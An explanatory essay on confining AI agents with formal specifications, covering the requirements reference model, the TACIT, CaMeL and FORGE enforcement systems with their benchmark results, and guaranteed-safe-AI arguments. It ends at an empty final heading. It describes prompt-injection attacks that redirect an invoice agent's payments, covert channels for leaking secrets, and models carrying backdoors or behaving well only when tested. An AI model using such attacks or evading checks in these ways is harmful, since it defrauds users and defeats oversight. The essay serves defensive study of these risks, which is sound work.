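# Where Risk Remains When AI Agents Are Confined by Formal Specifications

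## What a proof about software guarantees

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as a precise description requires. Testing checks only a sample of inputs, while a proof covers every input within the description's scope, including those nobody thought to try. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code this way. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message or paying a bill, and the same methods can hold it to fixed rules. But verified software has failed even though its proof was valid, and a formally confined agent can fail for the same reasons.

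Verifying a program starts with a *specification*, a statement in a formal language of what the program must do or must never do. Someone then constructs a proof that the code satisfies the specification, and a *checker* checks whether the proof is valid. In the most demanding projects, the checker is a proof assistant such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. An ordinary compiler performs a more limited check of the same kind when it rejects certain kinds of program.

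Since the checker examines every step, it hardly matters who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a language model can therefore be allowed to produce nonsense, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. This changes how much human work verification takes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. It contrasts this with OSS-Verify, a project of the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem, in which the Claude model wrote proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. A typical proof there runs to some 600,000 lines, and people can leave nearly all of it unread.

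Anyone relying on a proof still has to read its specification. OSS-Verify takes its specifications from fuzz harnesses, short test programs that feed random bytes to a library, and proves that a harness never crashes on any input below 64 MB. Lim and colleagues built a small library to show what this can miss. Its read function should limit each request to the bytes that remain in a stream of data, but the code limits it to the stream's total length. On a 64-byte stream, a program that asks for 40 bytes twice gets 16 bytes from memory beyond the end. The harness reads only once, so the proof that it cannot crash is correct, but programs that read more than once can still run past the end of the stream. The example shows that a library can have a serious bug despite a valid proof, which supports the broader specifications that Lim and colleagues propose. It doesn't show how often real libraries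 have such faults.

### Requirements and specifications

People usually want software to make something true of the world outside the computer. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses the word *requirement* only for such facts and gives the example of a lift. Passengers want the car to come to the floor where they pressed the button. The computer cannot move the car directly, but it can switch a motor and read sensors. A specification, in Jackson's sense, may mention only these points of contact between the machine and its environment.

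Facts about the lift have to connect the program's specification to the requirement. In Jackson's example, the sensor at each floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below floor level, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears and the car travels 12 inches instead, the program still meets its specification, but the car stops almost four inches above the floor. Jackson uses two terms from grammar to distinguish these descriptions. The requirement is optative because it expresses a wish, while the facts about the motor and sensor are indicative because somebody claims they are true.

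### The reference model

Pamela Zave and Jackson developed this into a general framework in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). In 2000, they and Carl and Elsa Gunter condensed it into *A reference model for requirements and specifications*, as Zave recounts in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*. The model has five parts.

A company might use an AI agent to pay its invoices under the rule "pay only payees on the register". The agent reads each invoice and requests a payment. An *enforcement layer*, software that allows or refuses each action, sits between the agent and the bank.

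| Symbol | Meaning | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| R | The requirement: what people want to be true in the world | No money reaches a fraudster |
| S | The specification: the precise statement that the program must satisfy | Every payment order sent to the bank names an account on the register |
| K | Knowledge of the surroundings | Each account on the register belongs to the supplier listed beside it, and the bank pays the account named in the order |
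| P | The program | The code in the enforcement layer that looks up each payee |
| M | The machine that runs the program, with the unverified code around it | The processor, the operating system, and the code that turns an approved request into a message to the bank |

The last item in the table is an example of *glue code*, also called a shim: unverified code that connects a verified part to networks, files, tools or other programs. Two lines then state what has to hold:

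P, M ⊢ S

S, K ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. The first line means that the program, running on the machine as described, produces the behaviour in S. The second means that this behaviour makes R true if the surroundings are as described. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are Requirements?*, explains the same two steps to students in words. Jackson, who writes E where the table has K, requires that the deduction use no other knowledge of the environment. Any fact about suppliers or banks that the argument relies on must therefore appear in K, where someone can question it.

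The language model is part of the surroundings, not part of P. It sends requests, and P must handle each one correctly however the model came to make it. The proof therefore does not depend on what goes on inside the model. This is fortunate because *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) points out that S itself becomes informal for learned systems, which leaves a checker with nothing exact to check.

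In practice a checker usually handles only the first line. R and K concern suppliers, clerks and thieves, so people argue the second line in ordinary prose. Godfrey and colleagues use a traffic light to show how loose that argument can be. The specification is that the light never shows green in both directions, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. The requirement follows only if drivers obey the law and cars work properly, and even then the lecturers call the deduction "hand-wavy". Mathematics can prove things about a model of the traffic, but people have to observe real traffic to find out whether the model matches it.

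### Four places where risk can remain

Suppose a fraudster receives money, so that R has failed. Either the system kept to S or it did not. If it kept to S and K was true, then S was not enough for R. If it kept to S and K was false, the fault lies in what people assumed about the surroundings. If the system broke S, then either M was not as described, or M was as described and the checker was wrong to accept P, because a valid proof excludes anything else. Every failure of R therefore involves at least one of four faults, and the invoice agent can suffer any of them:

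- S was not enough for R: a supplier on the register bills for goods it never delivered, and the agent pays.
- M was not as described: the glue code copies the account number from the invoice instead of the register, and a forged invoice sends the money to a thief.
- K was false: a fraudster talks a clerk into changing a supplier's account number on the register.
- The checker was wrong about P: an error in the checker lets through a program that skips the register for payments in foreign currency.

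How a failure is classified depends partly on what people wrote down. The dishonest supplier exposes a gap in S because K contains nothing about honesty. If K included the sentence "suppliers on the register bill only for what they deliver", the second line of the model would be a sound deduction, and the company would lose the same money because of a false assumption instead.

Godfrey and colleagues describe a real accident that shows this ambiguity. An airliner overran a runway after its control system refused the pilot's attempt to engage reverse thrust. The requirement was that reverse thrust be available if and only if the aircraft was moving on the runway. The specification made it available if and only if sensors detected turning wheels, on the assumption that a moving aircraft has turning wheels. But the runway was wet, and the wheels slid without turning. The lecturers describe the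 error both as a wrong assumption and as a mistake in the step from requirement to specification, and both descriptions are fair. When the requirement R can't be deduced from the specification S and the assumptions K, they offer three repairs: strengthen S, strengthen K, or weaken R. Strengthening K is the easiest to write, since it takes one more sentence, but it doesn't change the physical conditions on the runway.

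### Residual risk and the union bound

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after a safeguard is in place and working as designed. NIST's *residual risk* entry, in the glossary of the US standards agency, has nearly the same wording. For a proved enforcement layer, the four faults give a ceiling on this risk. Over a fixed period, say a year of payments:

Pr(R fails) ≤ Pr(S not enough) + Pr(M not as described) + Pr(K false) + Pr(checker wrong about P)

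The first term on the right is the chance that a loss occurs even though K was true and the system kept to S. The inequality is called the union bound, or Boole's inequality, and it holds whether or not the faults are independent. Suppose two faults each have a 1% chance of occurring in the year. The chance of at least one is 2% if they never occur together, 1.99% if they are independent, and 1% if they always occur together. The sum, 2%, is an upper limit in all three cases because an overlap between faults counts once on the left of the inequality and more than once on the right.

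This is useful because the faults probably overlap. An engineer who misreads the bank's manual may put the same mistake into the specification and the glue code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software written by AI coding agents, similarly warns about an agent that writes both code and tests and satisfies both with one wrong assumption. A single fault can be enough to cause harm here, so the chances add. Independence would matter if the four were successive barriers that all had to fail before harm occurred, because it would let one multiply the chances and get a very small number.

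The bound is only an upper limit, since a false assumption may do no damage for years, and the four probabilities in it have to be estimated separately. It still helps show where more work would reduce the risk most. Suppose the probabilities are 3% for the specification, 2% for the machine and glue code, 4% for the surroundings and 0.1% for the checker. These invented figures give a bound of 9.1%, which a perfect checker would lower only to 9.0%.

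### The trusted computing base

The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for a proved guarantee to hold in practice. NIST's entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* uses the term more narrowly, for the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a security policy. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, also counts the specification and the verification tools. The wider sense fits the four faults better. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for a family of cryptographic proofs, explains that the specification is included because a checker will pass a proof of a vacuous or misstated theorem, even though such a proof establishes nothing. A *vacuous specification* is one that a program satisfies because it constrains nothing that can occur. If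 the company's rule applied only to payments labelled "invoice", and the agent's payment tool labelled every payment "transfer", the proof would succeed even though the register gave no protection.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually frank account of what such a base contains. The developers assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors are correct, and they leave about 1,200 lines of start-up code outside the current proof. They assume that the hardware works as their model predicts, and that devices able to write directly to memory are absent or well behaved. They also assume that the proof assistant checked this particular proof correctly, but they consider an error there very unlikely and advise worried readers to focus on the other assumptions. Much of the value of verification comes from an explicit list like this, because a reviewer can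 examine a few specific statements instead of many thousands of lines of code.

Reviewers have much the same work to do when AI writes the proofs. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents did most of the proving, but people still have to judge whether the formal specification is right, whether the proved properties are the right ones for the code, and what must be trusted for the results to hold.

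### The confinement problem

The idea of running an untrusted program inside limits it cannot break is much older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who gives confidential data to a service somebody else wrote and wants to be sure the service cannot pass the data to anyone else. Lampson calls this the confinement problem. He asks for a solution that works for an arbitrary program, without assuming that the program is benign, and a designer who confines an AI agent wants the same thing.

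One sufficient rule is total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson dismisses it as impractical, since even a request to read a file is a call on the operating system. His second rule lets a confined program call others if the customer either trusts them or confines them too. The difficulty then becomes making the operating system trustworthy. Lampson sorts possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are files and other records that an outsider can read later. Legitimate channels carry information the service has to send anyway. In his example, a service encodes a few bits of the customer's data in the amount it bills. Covert channels were never meant to carry information, such as the load a program puts on a shared computer, which another program can measure.

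Lampson addresses leaks and sets aside the other way a service can harm its customer, which is failing to do what it promised. He sees no general technical solution to such failures short of certifying the program, but notes that wrong results leave evidence, while a leak generally leaves none. Both risks apply to the invoice agent, because its enforcement layer has to stop wrong payments and even a correct payment can leak a secret. Instructions planted in an invoice could redirect the agent, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The agent could then copy confidential prices into the reference line of a payment to a registered supplier, and every order would still satisfy S.

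Lampson's remedy for legitimate and covert channels is to let the caller determine what goes into them. The company could require that each reference line contain only the invoice number and that each amount match an approved purchase order. The agent could still leak information by choosing the minute at which it pays. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For a customer willing to accept some leakage, he suggested a less demanding approach: limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

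## How types and policies confine an AI agent

A rule such as "pay only payees on the register" has no effect until software enforces it, which software can do in two ways. The agent can write its intended actions as a program, and a compiler checks the program's *types*, labels that let the compiler reject forbidden uses before the program runs. Or the agent can act one step at a time, and a separate engine checks each action against a *policy*, which specifies the actions the agent may take.

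### Types that track what code can reach

TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types) uses a compiler to confine an agent. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a defence that holds even if an attacker controls the agent's language model. The agent can call tools only by submitting short programs in Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language. Only programs that compile will run, and they can reach files, networks and other software only through a small library.

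The library provides *capabilities*, which are unforgeable references that each let the holder use one resource in stated ways. Suppose `notes` is a capability for a text file. A function that writes text to that file has the type `String ->{notes} Unit`, which means that it takes text, returns no useful value, and can reach `notes`. The braces hold the *capture set*, which lists the capabilities that the function might reach. The compiler infers this set from the code. The set may include a capability that the function never uses, but it should never omit one that the function could use. A function of type `String -> Unit` has an empty capture set. It is *pure*, meaning it can compute a result but cannot write a file, send a message or change anything else outside itself.

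The library returns confidential data inside a wrapper called `Classified`, and agent code cannot take the data out. It can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the hidden data and wraps the result again. Because `map` accepts only pure functions, the function cannot send the data elsewhere. If the agent prints a wrapped value, it gets a row of asterisks.

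The invoice agent could use the wrapper to tell a user an invoice's total. In the program below, `readFile` returns the invoice as wrapped text, `prompt` asks a second language model a question, and `displaySecurely` shows wrapped text to the user but not to the agent.

```scala
val invoice = readFile("acme-march.txt")
val total = invoice.map { text =>
  prompt(s"What total does this invoice state?\n$text")
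}
displaySecurely(total)
```

The compiler accepts this program because `prompt` needs no capability, so the function inside `map` is pure. Any instructions a fraudster planted in the invoice reach only the second model. That model has no tools, so the worst it can do is return a wrong total.

Now suppose the agent tries to copy the invoice into an ordinary file, which it could read back a moment later:

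```scala
requestFileSystem(".") {
  val notes = access("notes.txt")
  invoice.map { text => notes.write(text) }
}
```

The compiler rejects this one because the function has the type `String ->{notes} Unit` and `map` requires an empty capture set. In Lampson's terms, the check has closed a storage channel. Odersky and colleagues show several such errors from programs that agents wrote during their tests, including a program that tried to print a GitHub key. The compiler also stops a program from keeping `notes` for later. The file capability lasts only until the block in braces ends, and the compiler rejects any block whose result could still reach it.

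### Payments under TACIT

Odersky and colleagues built a banking interface for one of their tests. Its `sendMoney` function takes the recipient's account number as plain text. An account number extracted from an invoice stays inside the wrapper, so passing it to `sendMoney` is a type error. This blocks the forged invoice, but it also blocks genuine ones, because the wrapper treats every account number and amount alike. To pay anything, the agent must get these details from somewhere else, such as the user's request. Alternatively, the company can add a library function that unwraps the invoice, checks the payee and pays, but the payment's safety then depends on that function.

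The company could also turn the register rule into a type. It could define a type `Payee` whose values only the register's lookup function can create, and make `sendMoney` accept a `Payee` instead of text. Agent code could then not pass `sendMoney` an account outside the register. The lookup would still happen at run time, since the register can change after the code is compiled.

The wrapper protects payments only if the library uses it. Odersky and colleagues argue that a harmful prompt injection must either move private data somewhere it should not go or trigger a capability that the agent was not given. The invoice agent is a counterexample because it was given `sendMoney`. If invoices arrived as plain text, planted instructions could lead it to write a thief's account number into its next program. No private data would move, and the program would compile if the account number's type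 were ordinary text.

### What TACIT needs and what it trusts

TACIT's guarantee depends on three properties of the language the agent writes in. *Capability safety* means code cannot forge a capability or hide its use of one. *Capability completeness* means capabilities govern every effect that matters for safety, except those the runtime can contain. *Local purity* means the type system can restrict a piece of code to a stated set of capabilities, which may be empty.

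Full Scala lacks capability safety. It has type casts, which relabel a value without checking it, and reflection, which lets a program inspect and call its own parts indirectly. Either could make a function that writes files look pure. TACIT therefore compiles agent code in a "safe mode" that bans both, along with several other features. It cannot ban exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because any division by zero can raise one. An agent could use an exception to leak a secret, so the runtime catches exceptions and turns them into ordinary values that the library can wrap like any other.

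Completeness depends on whoever writes the library. If the author forgot to declare that `sendMoney` uses a capability, the compiler would treat the method as pure, and the agent could call it inside `map` with the account number from a forged invoice. The published signature of `sendMoney` lists no capability, but Scala can attach one to the object that a method belongs to, so a reviewer checking for this mistake also has to read that object's definition.

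Odersky and colleagues list what has to be trusted: the Scala compiler, the capability library, the runtime that executes the checked code, and any local language model that processes secrets. The reusable part of the library has about 1,000 lines, and each application adds its own interface, which is a few hundred lines long in the two customer-service cases they describe. Machine-checked proofs cover the core of the type system, but nobody has yet proved that safe mode has the properties claimed for it.

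Library code can also opt out of the checks. For example, a library might speed up a slow function by storing earlier results in a table. Safe mode forbids writing to the table because it is a side effect, even though no caller could notice it. If the programmer marks the module `@assumeSafe`, the compiler accepts it without applying the safe-mode restrictions. Somebody has to verify, by hand or by proof, that the table holds only earlier results and that the function always returns the same answer for the same input. Each mark is an assumption that the compiler has not proved, but reviewers can search the code for these marks.

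### How TACIT performed

The main safety test used a small software project with a directory of secrets, including passwords for online services and confidential reports. Odersky and colleagues paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted attacks, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker and either asked for the secrets outright or gave a pretext, such as an emergency change of passwords. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, each went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and once with them in plain text.

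With the wrapper, no secret appeared in any output. Without it, Sonnet kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax in 91.6%. These averages overstate how well the models protect secrets, because most trials used planted attacks, which both models were good at resisting. Sonnet leaked secrets in none of the 120 planted-attack trials and MiniMax in three. When the user was the attacker, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 of the 11 trials and MiniMax in 8.

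So the types made their clearest difference against malicious users. Sonnet's 120 planted-attack trials cannot show any benefit from the types, because Sonnet leaked nothing with or without them. All the attacks tried to persuade the model, and none searched for an error in the compiler, so they did not test the checker's soundness.

The agents could still do ordinary tasks with the wrapper. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with it and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Hiding data from a model is unlikely to make it better at its job, and Odersky and colleagues suspect that their setup caused the difference. Sonnet often ran out of turns or time in the unwrapped trials, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack instead of finishing the task.

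They also compared Scala programs with ordinary tool calls on two standard benchmarks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala. At most 7.9% of programs in these tests needed a second attempt after a compiler error. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% with tool calls to 41.7% with Scala. These results show that models can write typed code with little loss of performance. They are weaker evidence of how much confinement lowers performance, because the customer-service interface returns customer records as plain data and does not wrap anything.

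### CaMeL: a plan made before anyone reads the invoice

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, also keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do, but it checks actions as they happen. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, which uses two language models and an interpreter. Suppose a user asks the invoice agent to pay Acme's March invoice.

1. The *privileged* model sees the request but not the invoice. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python: read the invoice, extract the account number and the total, send the money.
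2. The interpreter runs the plan. When it needs something from the invoice, it passes the text to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and returns only a value of the requested kind, such as an account number.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a Python function written for that tool examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

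Text planted in the invoice cannot add a step to the plan, because the plan was finished before either model read the invoice. But it can still change a value. If a forged invoice lists a thief's account number, the plan would send the payment there. CaMeL can catch this because the tags show that the account number came from an untrusted file, and the payment policy can block any recipient with such a source.

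Nikolaou and colleagues write a rule of this sort in temporal logic, a notation for properties of whole sequences of steps:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path". The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount derives from an untrusted source. It would be too strict for the invoice agent, since the payment amount always comes from the invoice. The company would need a weaker rule that requires the account to come from the register but allows the amount to come from the invoice if it matches an approved purchase order.

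CaMeL tests such conditions only when the plan reaches the tool call. CaMeLoT, an extension built by Nikolaou and colleagues, also checks the whole plan before anything runs. It converts the plan into a finite map of the points that execution can reach, and a program called a model checker searches this map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT sends the path back to the privileged model as feedback for a new plan. A plan that pays ten suppliers and only then asks for approval would fail before the first payment.

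Checking whole plans also allows a policy to require that something eventually happens, for instance that every payment ends up in the ledger, which a check on a single call cannot do. It does cause some false alarms. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it may reject a plan that would have been safe in practice. Rules that depend on actual values, such as whether an amount matches a purchase order, can still only be checked when the plan runs.

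Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, consider the problems a large company would have using CaMeL. Every tool needs its own policy function, and with hundreds of tools the functions are likely to become inconsistent. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, although an attacker may have persuaded the user to paste it in. It does not inspect the agent's final answer either, so a sentence planted in an invoice ("forward this file to the auditor") could appear in a summary and persuade a clerk to act on it. Finally, a plan can leak a secret number through one of Lampson's covert channels. If a loop in the plan fetches a harmless web page that number of times, anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

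Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection during everyday tasks. The figures are percentages of user tasks completed.

| Domain | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8 | 56.9 | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 53.8 | 50.5 | 81.4 | 52.9 |
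| Slack | 48.6 | 40.0 | 68.6 | 47.6 |
| Travel | 1.4 | 64.3 | 74.3 | 68.6 |

TACIT and CaMeL each let through one attack in 1,926 trials. TACIT's failure is debatable because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended another. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' task success comparable, which is fair for banking. With o4-mini-high, though, TACIT's completion rate was 28 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on workspace tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks, while CaMeL with Gemini completed almost no travel tasks. The CaMeL figures come from its own developers' runs, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap. The comparison doesn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how much either system reduces task success.

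### Datalog rules over an agent's history

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. A company may want a manager's approval before any large payment, and the approval might come through a different agent. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes a system for such rules, first called PCAS and now FORGE. It wraps the functions through which the agent acts, without changing the agent's reasoning. The wrappers record every message, tool call and result as an event, link it to earlier events that may have influenced it, and block each action until a policy engine allows it.

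The rules below adapt a rule that Palumbo and colleagues used on AgentDojo so that it applies to the invoice agent. They are written in Datalog, a language of if-then statements about facts. In Datalog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Evaluation of a Datalog program always finishes.

```
Tainted(e)   :- Untrusted(e).
Tainted(e)   :- LinkedTo(e, earlier), Tainted(earlier).
Anchored(x)  :- OnRegister(x).
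Deny(p)      :- Payment(p), Tainted(p), PaysTo(p, x), not Anchored(x).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted text or is linked to an earlier tainted event. An invoice from outside is untrusted, the model's next message is linked to the invoice, and the payment is linked to the message, so the payment is tainted too. The last rule blocks a tainted payment to any account that isn't on the register. If the account is on the register, the payment can go through even though the agent has just read an untrusted document. A denial overrides any rule that would allow the action.

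These four lines don't cover a payment request that names no account, because `PaysTo` then matches nothing and the last rule never applies. In AgentDojo's bank, for example, an agent can change the amount of a scheduled payment without repeating the recipient. Palumbo and colleagues therefore add a rule that refuses any tainted action whose destination field is empty.

FORGE guarantees that actions the rules deny will not happen, provided two conditions hold. The first is *complete mediation*, which means that every effect the agent can have passes through the enforcement layer. A program that opens its own network connection, outside the functions that FORGE wraps, escapes the rules. The second is that the recorded events and links are accurate. Extra links only cause more refusals, but a missing link can hide that a payment depends on a forged invoice. The rules must also be right, because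 FORGE blocks only the actions they deny.

### What enforcement changed

In one test, a group of five agents studied the side effects of drugs and had to get approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. When the rule was only in their instructions, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, no unapproved queries went through, and the agents responded to each refusal by asking for approval. They reached the right medical answer in all 15 trials under both conditions.

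The system's best-known figure comes from the customer service benchmark τ²-bench, where Palumbo and colleagues first reported that enforcement raised compliance from 48% to 93%. These were pass rates on six tasks picked to provoke particular violations. The six failures that remained under enforcement were mistakes that broke no rule, such as leaving a passenger off a booking. A later run is a better guide to ordinary use because it covered all 164 airline and retail tasks. Across three models and 1,968 trials in each condition, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

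Nearly all of the gain on the airline tasks came from those in which FORGE refused at least one action. Success on these tasks rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, and it did not change on the others. FORGE explains each refusal, and the models often used the explanation to find a permitted alternative.

The count of zero violations under enforcement covers only the rules that somebody had translated into Datalog. The written policies for both the airline and the shop also require agents to make only one tool call at a time, but nobody had encoded this requirement. With FORGE running, the airline agents broke it in 34.0% of the turns in which they called tools, compared with 34.5% without FORGE.

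Tests on AgentDojo show the drawbacks of stricter rules. Palumbo and colleagues ran GPT-4o on it and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

| Enforcement | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Rules on the source of each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
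| One trust label for everything the agent has read | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

Under the single label, an agent can take no consequential action after reading one untrusted document. An invoice agent could hardly work, because it reads an untrusted document before every payment. Rules that trace each argument stop almost as many attacks and allow nearly twice as many tasks, but they still reduce task completion by about 21 percentage points when nobody is attacking.

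The 0.9% also overstates how often attacks succeeded. It represents 43 attacks that the benchmark scored as successes, but in 33 of them FORGE had refused every harmful call. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its answer to the user without calling a tool, so the policy engine had nothing to refuse.

Companies mostly write their rules in English, so someone must translate them into formal policies. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline's policy five times, and they revised each version until it agreed with a language-model judge on every decision in a set of recorded conversations. They then tested each version on 15 new trials. The translated policies scored between 67% and 100%, while a hand-written policy scored 100%. In seven of the eight failures, the translated policy refused a cancellation that it should have allowed. The recorded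 conversations contained no permissible cancellations, so a policy that refused every cancellation could still agree with the judge every time.

### What each approach can express and must trust

| | TACIT | CaMeL | FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it checks | Before a program runs; some limits, such as file paths, during the run | At each tool call; with CaMeLoT, also before the plan starts | At each action |
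| What it expresses well | Which resources a piece of code can reach | Where each value came from and who may read it | Conditions on arguments, approvals and past events, across several agents |
| What must be right | Compiler, library, runtime, any local model given secrets | Interpreter, tags, policy functions, the user's request | Wrappers, recorded events, policy engine, rules |
| What it leaves open | Timing, outside programs, harmful uses of granted capabilities | Final answers, timing, loop counts | Final answers, channels without a wrapper |

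A type check covers every run of a program, whatever the input, and rejects an unsafe program before it can do harm. But a compiler can't check facts that may change after compilation, such as the entries in a register. Even TACIT leaves some checks to the runtime, which refuses any file path outside the directory that the agent was granted. Policies handle changing facts easily. "Two managers must approve any payment above €10,000" takes a few lines of Datalog. To enforce the same rule with types, the library would have to issue approval tokens, and `sendMoney` would have to require two of them from different people.

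Types work better than policies inside a computation, because the compiler can establish that a function that reads an invoice sends nothing. FORGE monitors only the events around a language model, so it must treat a message as depending on everything the model was shown, and it therefore blocks some harmless actions. TACIT avoids this problem by never showing wrapped text to the agent's main model. A sandbox around the whole agent is coarser than either. As Odersky and colleagues point out, it may permit both reading a private file and calling an outside service, which lets the agent leak the file's contents by sending them to the service. A kernel such as seL4 can also confine each program running on it to listed capabilities.

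These approaches can be combined. Odersky and colleagues suggest attaching run-time checks to the operations in TACIT's library, and the body of `sendMoney` would be a natural place to look up the payee. Datalog rules can also call a language model to judge a text, for instance to decide whether a message reveals someone's medical appointments. The decision is only as reliable as that model, and Palumbo and colleagues warn that privacy is breached whenever the model overlooks a reason to treat a text as private.

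Errors in the trusted parts also create different risks in the two designs. Under TACIT, a possibly hostile model writes a new program for the compiler at every step, so it has unlimited chances to find one that the compiler wrongly accepts. Under FORGE, the model supplies only requests and their arguments, and the rules stay fixed, so an attacker would do better to look for an action that FORGE does not intercept or a harmful payment that the rules allow.

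## The view that formal limits hold however capable the agent is

TACIT, CaMeL and FORGE all restrict an agent without changing the language model inside it. Some researchers conclude that such limits can hold however capable the model becomes. A more capable model may make cleverer requests, but a correct enforcement layer blocks every forbidden one, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Odersky and colleagues contrast their aim, to "make the *medium* safe", with attempts to make the model trustworthy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, also urges designers to treat the model as an untrusted component and to enforce security around it as well as making it harder to fool.

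### Why passing tests is not enough

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) state the view most boldly in *Provably safe systems*: "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". They argue that tests offer no such assurance, because a test can reveal a problem but cannot show that none exists. A stronger attacker could find the faults that testers miss.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release, but whose safeguards users got around within a day. The paper also describes two problems that more such testing would not solve. Somebody could plant a backdoor that testers have almost no chance of finding unless they know its trigger, or a model could recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then.

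Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But that estimate would no longer hold if human drivers got used to such cars and started to drive more aggressively around them, or if an attacker deliberately changed the conditions.

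Tegmark and Omohundro add an argument from logic. A computer has a finite number of states, so a safety property either holds in every state the computer can reach or fails in at least one. If it holds in all of them, a proof exists, since one could in principle check the states one at a time. If no proof exists, there must be a way to violate the property, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is right for a computer that somebody has described completely. But a proof can exist without anyone having found it, so an unverified system may still be safe. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can be sure a system is safe without a proof.

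Tegmark and Omohundro's remedy is *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will obey given rules. Secure hardware would run only such programs. An AI could write both the program and the proof, but people would write the checker, which can be very short. They cite a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath. They also expect most powerful AI systems to consist eventually of ordinary verified code, with neural networks used mainly to discover the algorithms. That goes well beyond confinement, which leaves the neural network running and limits what it can do.

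### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, call their broader framework *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three components:

- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable
- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

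The framework's safety specification is closer to what Jackson calls a requirement, because it concerns the world and not just the machine's inputs and outputs. The world model corresponds to K, the knowledge of the surroundings. For the invoice agent, it would have to cover suppliers, clerks and thieves as well as software. The framework is therefore meant to let a machine check the step from S and K to R, which people usually argue in prose.

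The guarantee can be a proof that the AI never violates the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and a standard set of tests is level 2. They ask for at least level 8. At that level, the method would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and a formula gives the amount left uncovered when it stops.

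They also show how errors in the world model weaken a proof. Suppose the specification covers n steps and the world model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε. An AI that provably meets the specification in the model should then meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, this lower limit is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The proof remains valid, but it gives less assurance the longer the agent runs.

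Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two safeguards. Operators could deploy an AI for a limited period, then stop it or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They could also watch for signs that the world model is wrong and, if any appear, hand control to a simpler backup system. In either case, the AI's outputs would reach the world only after the verifier approved them.

### ARIA's change of course

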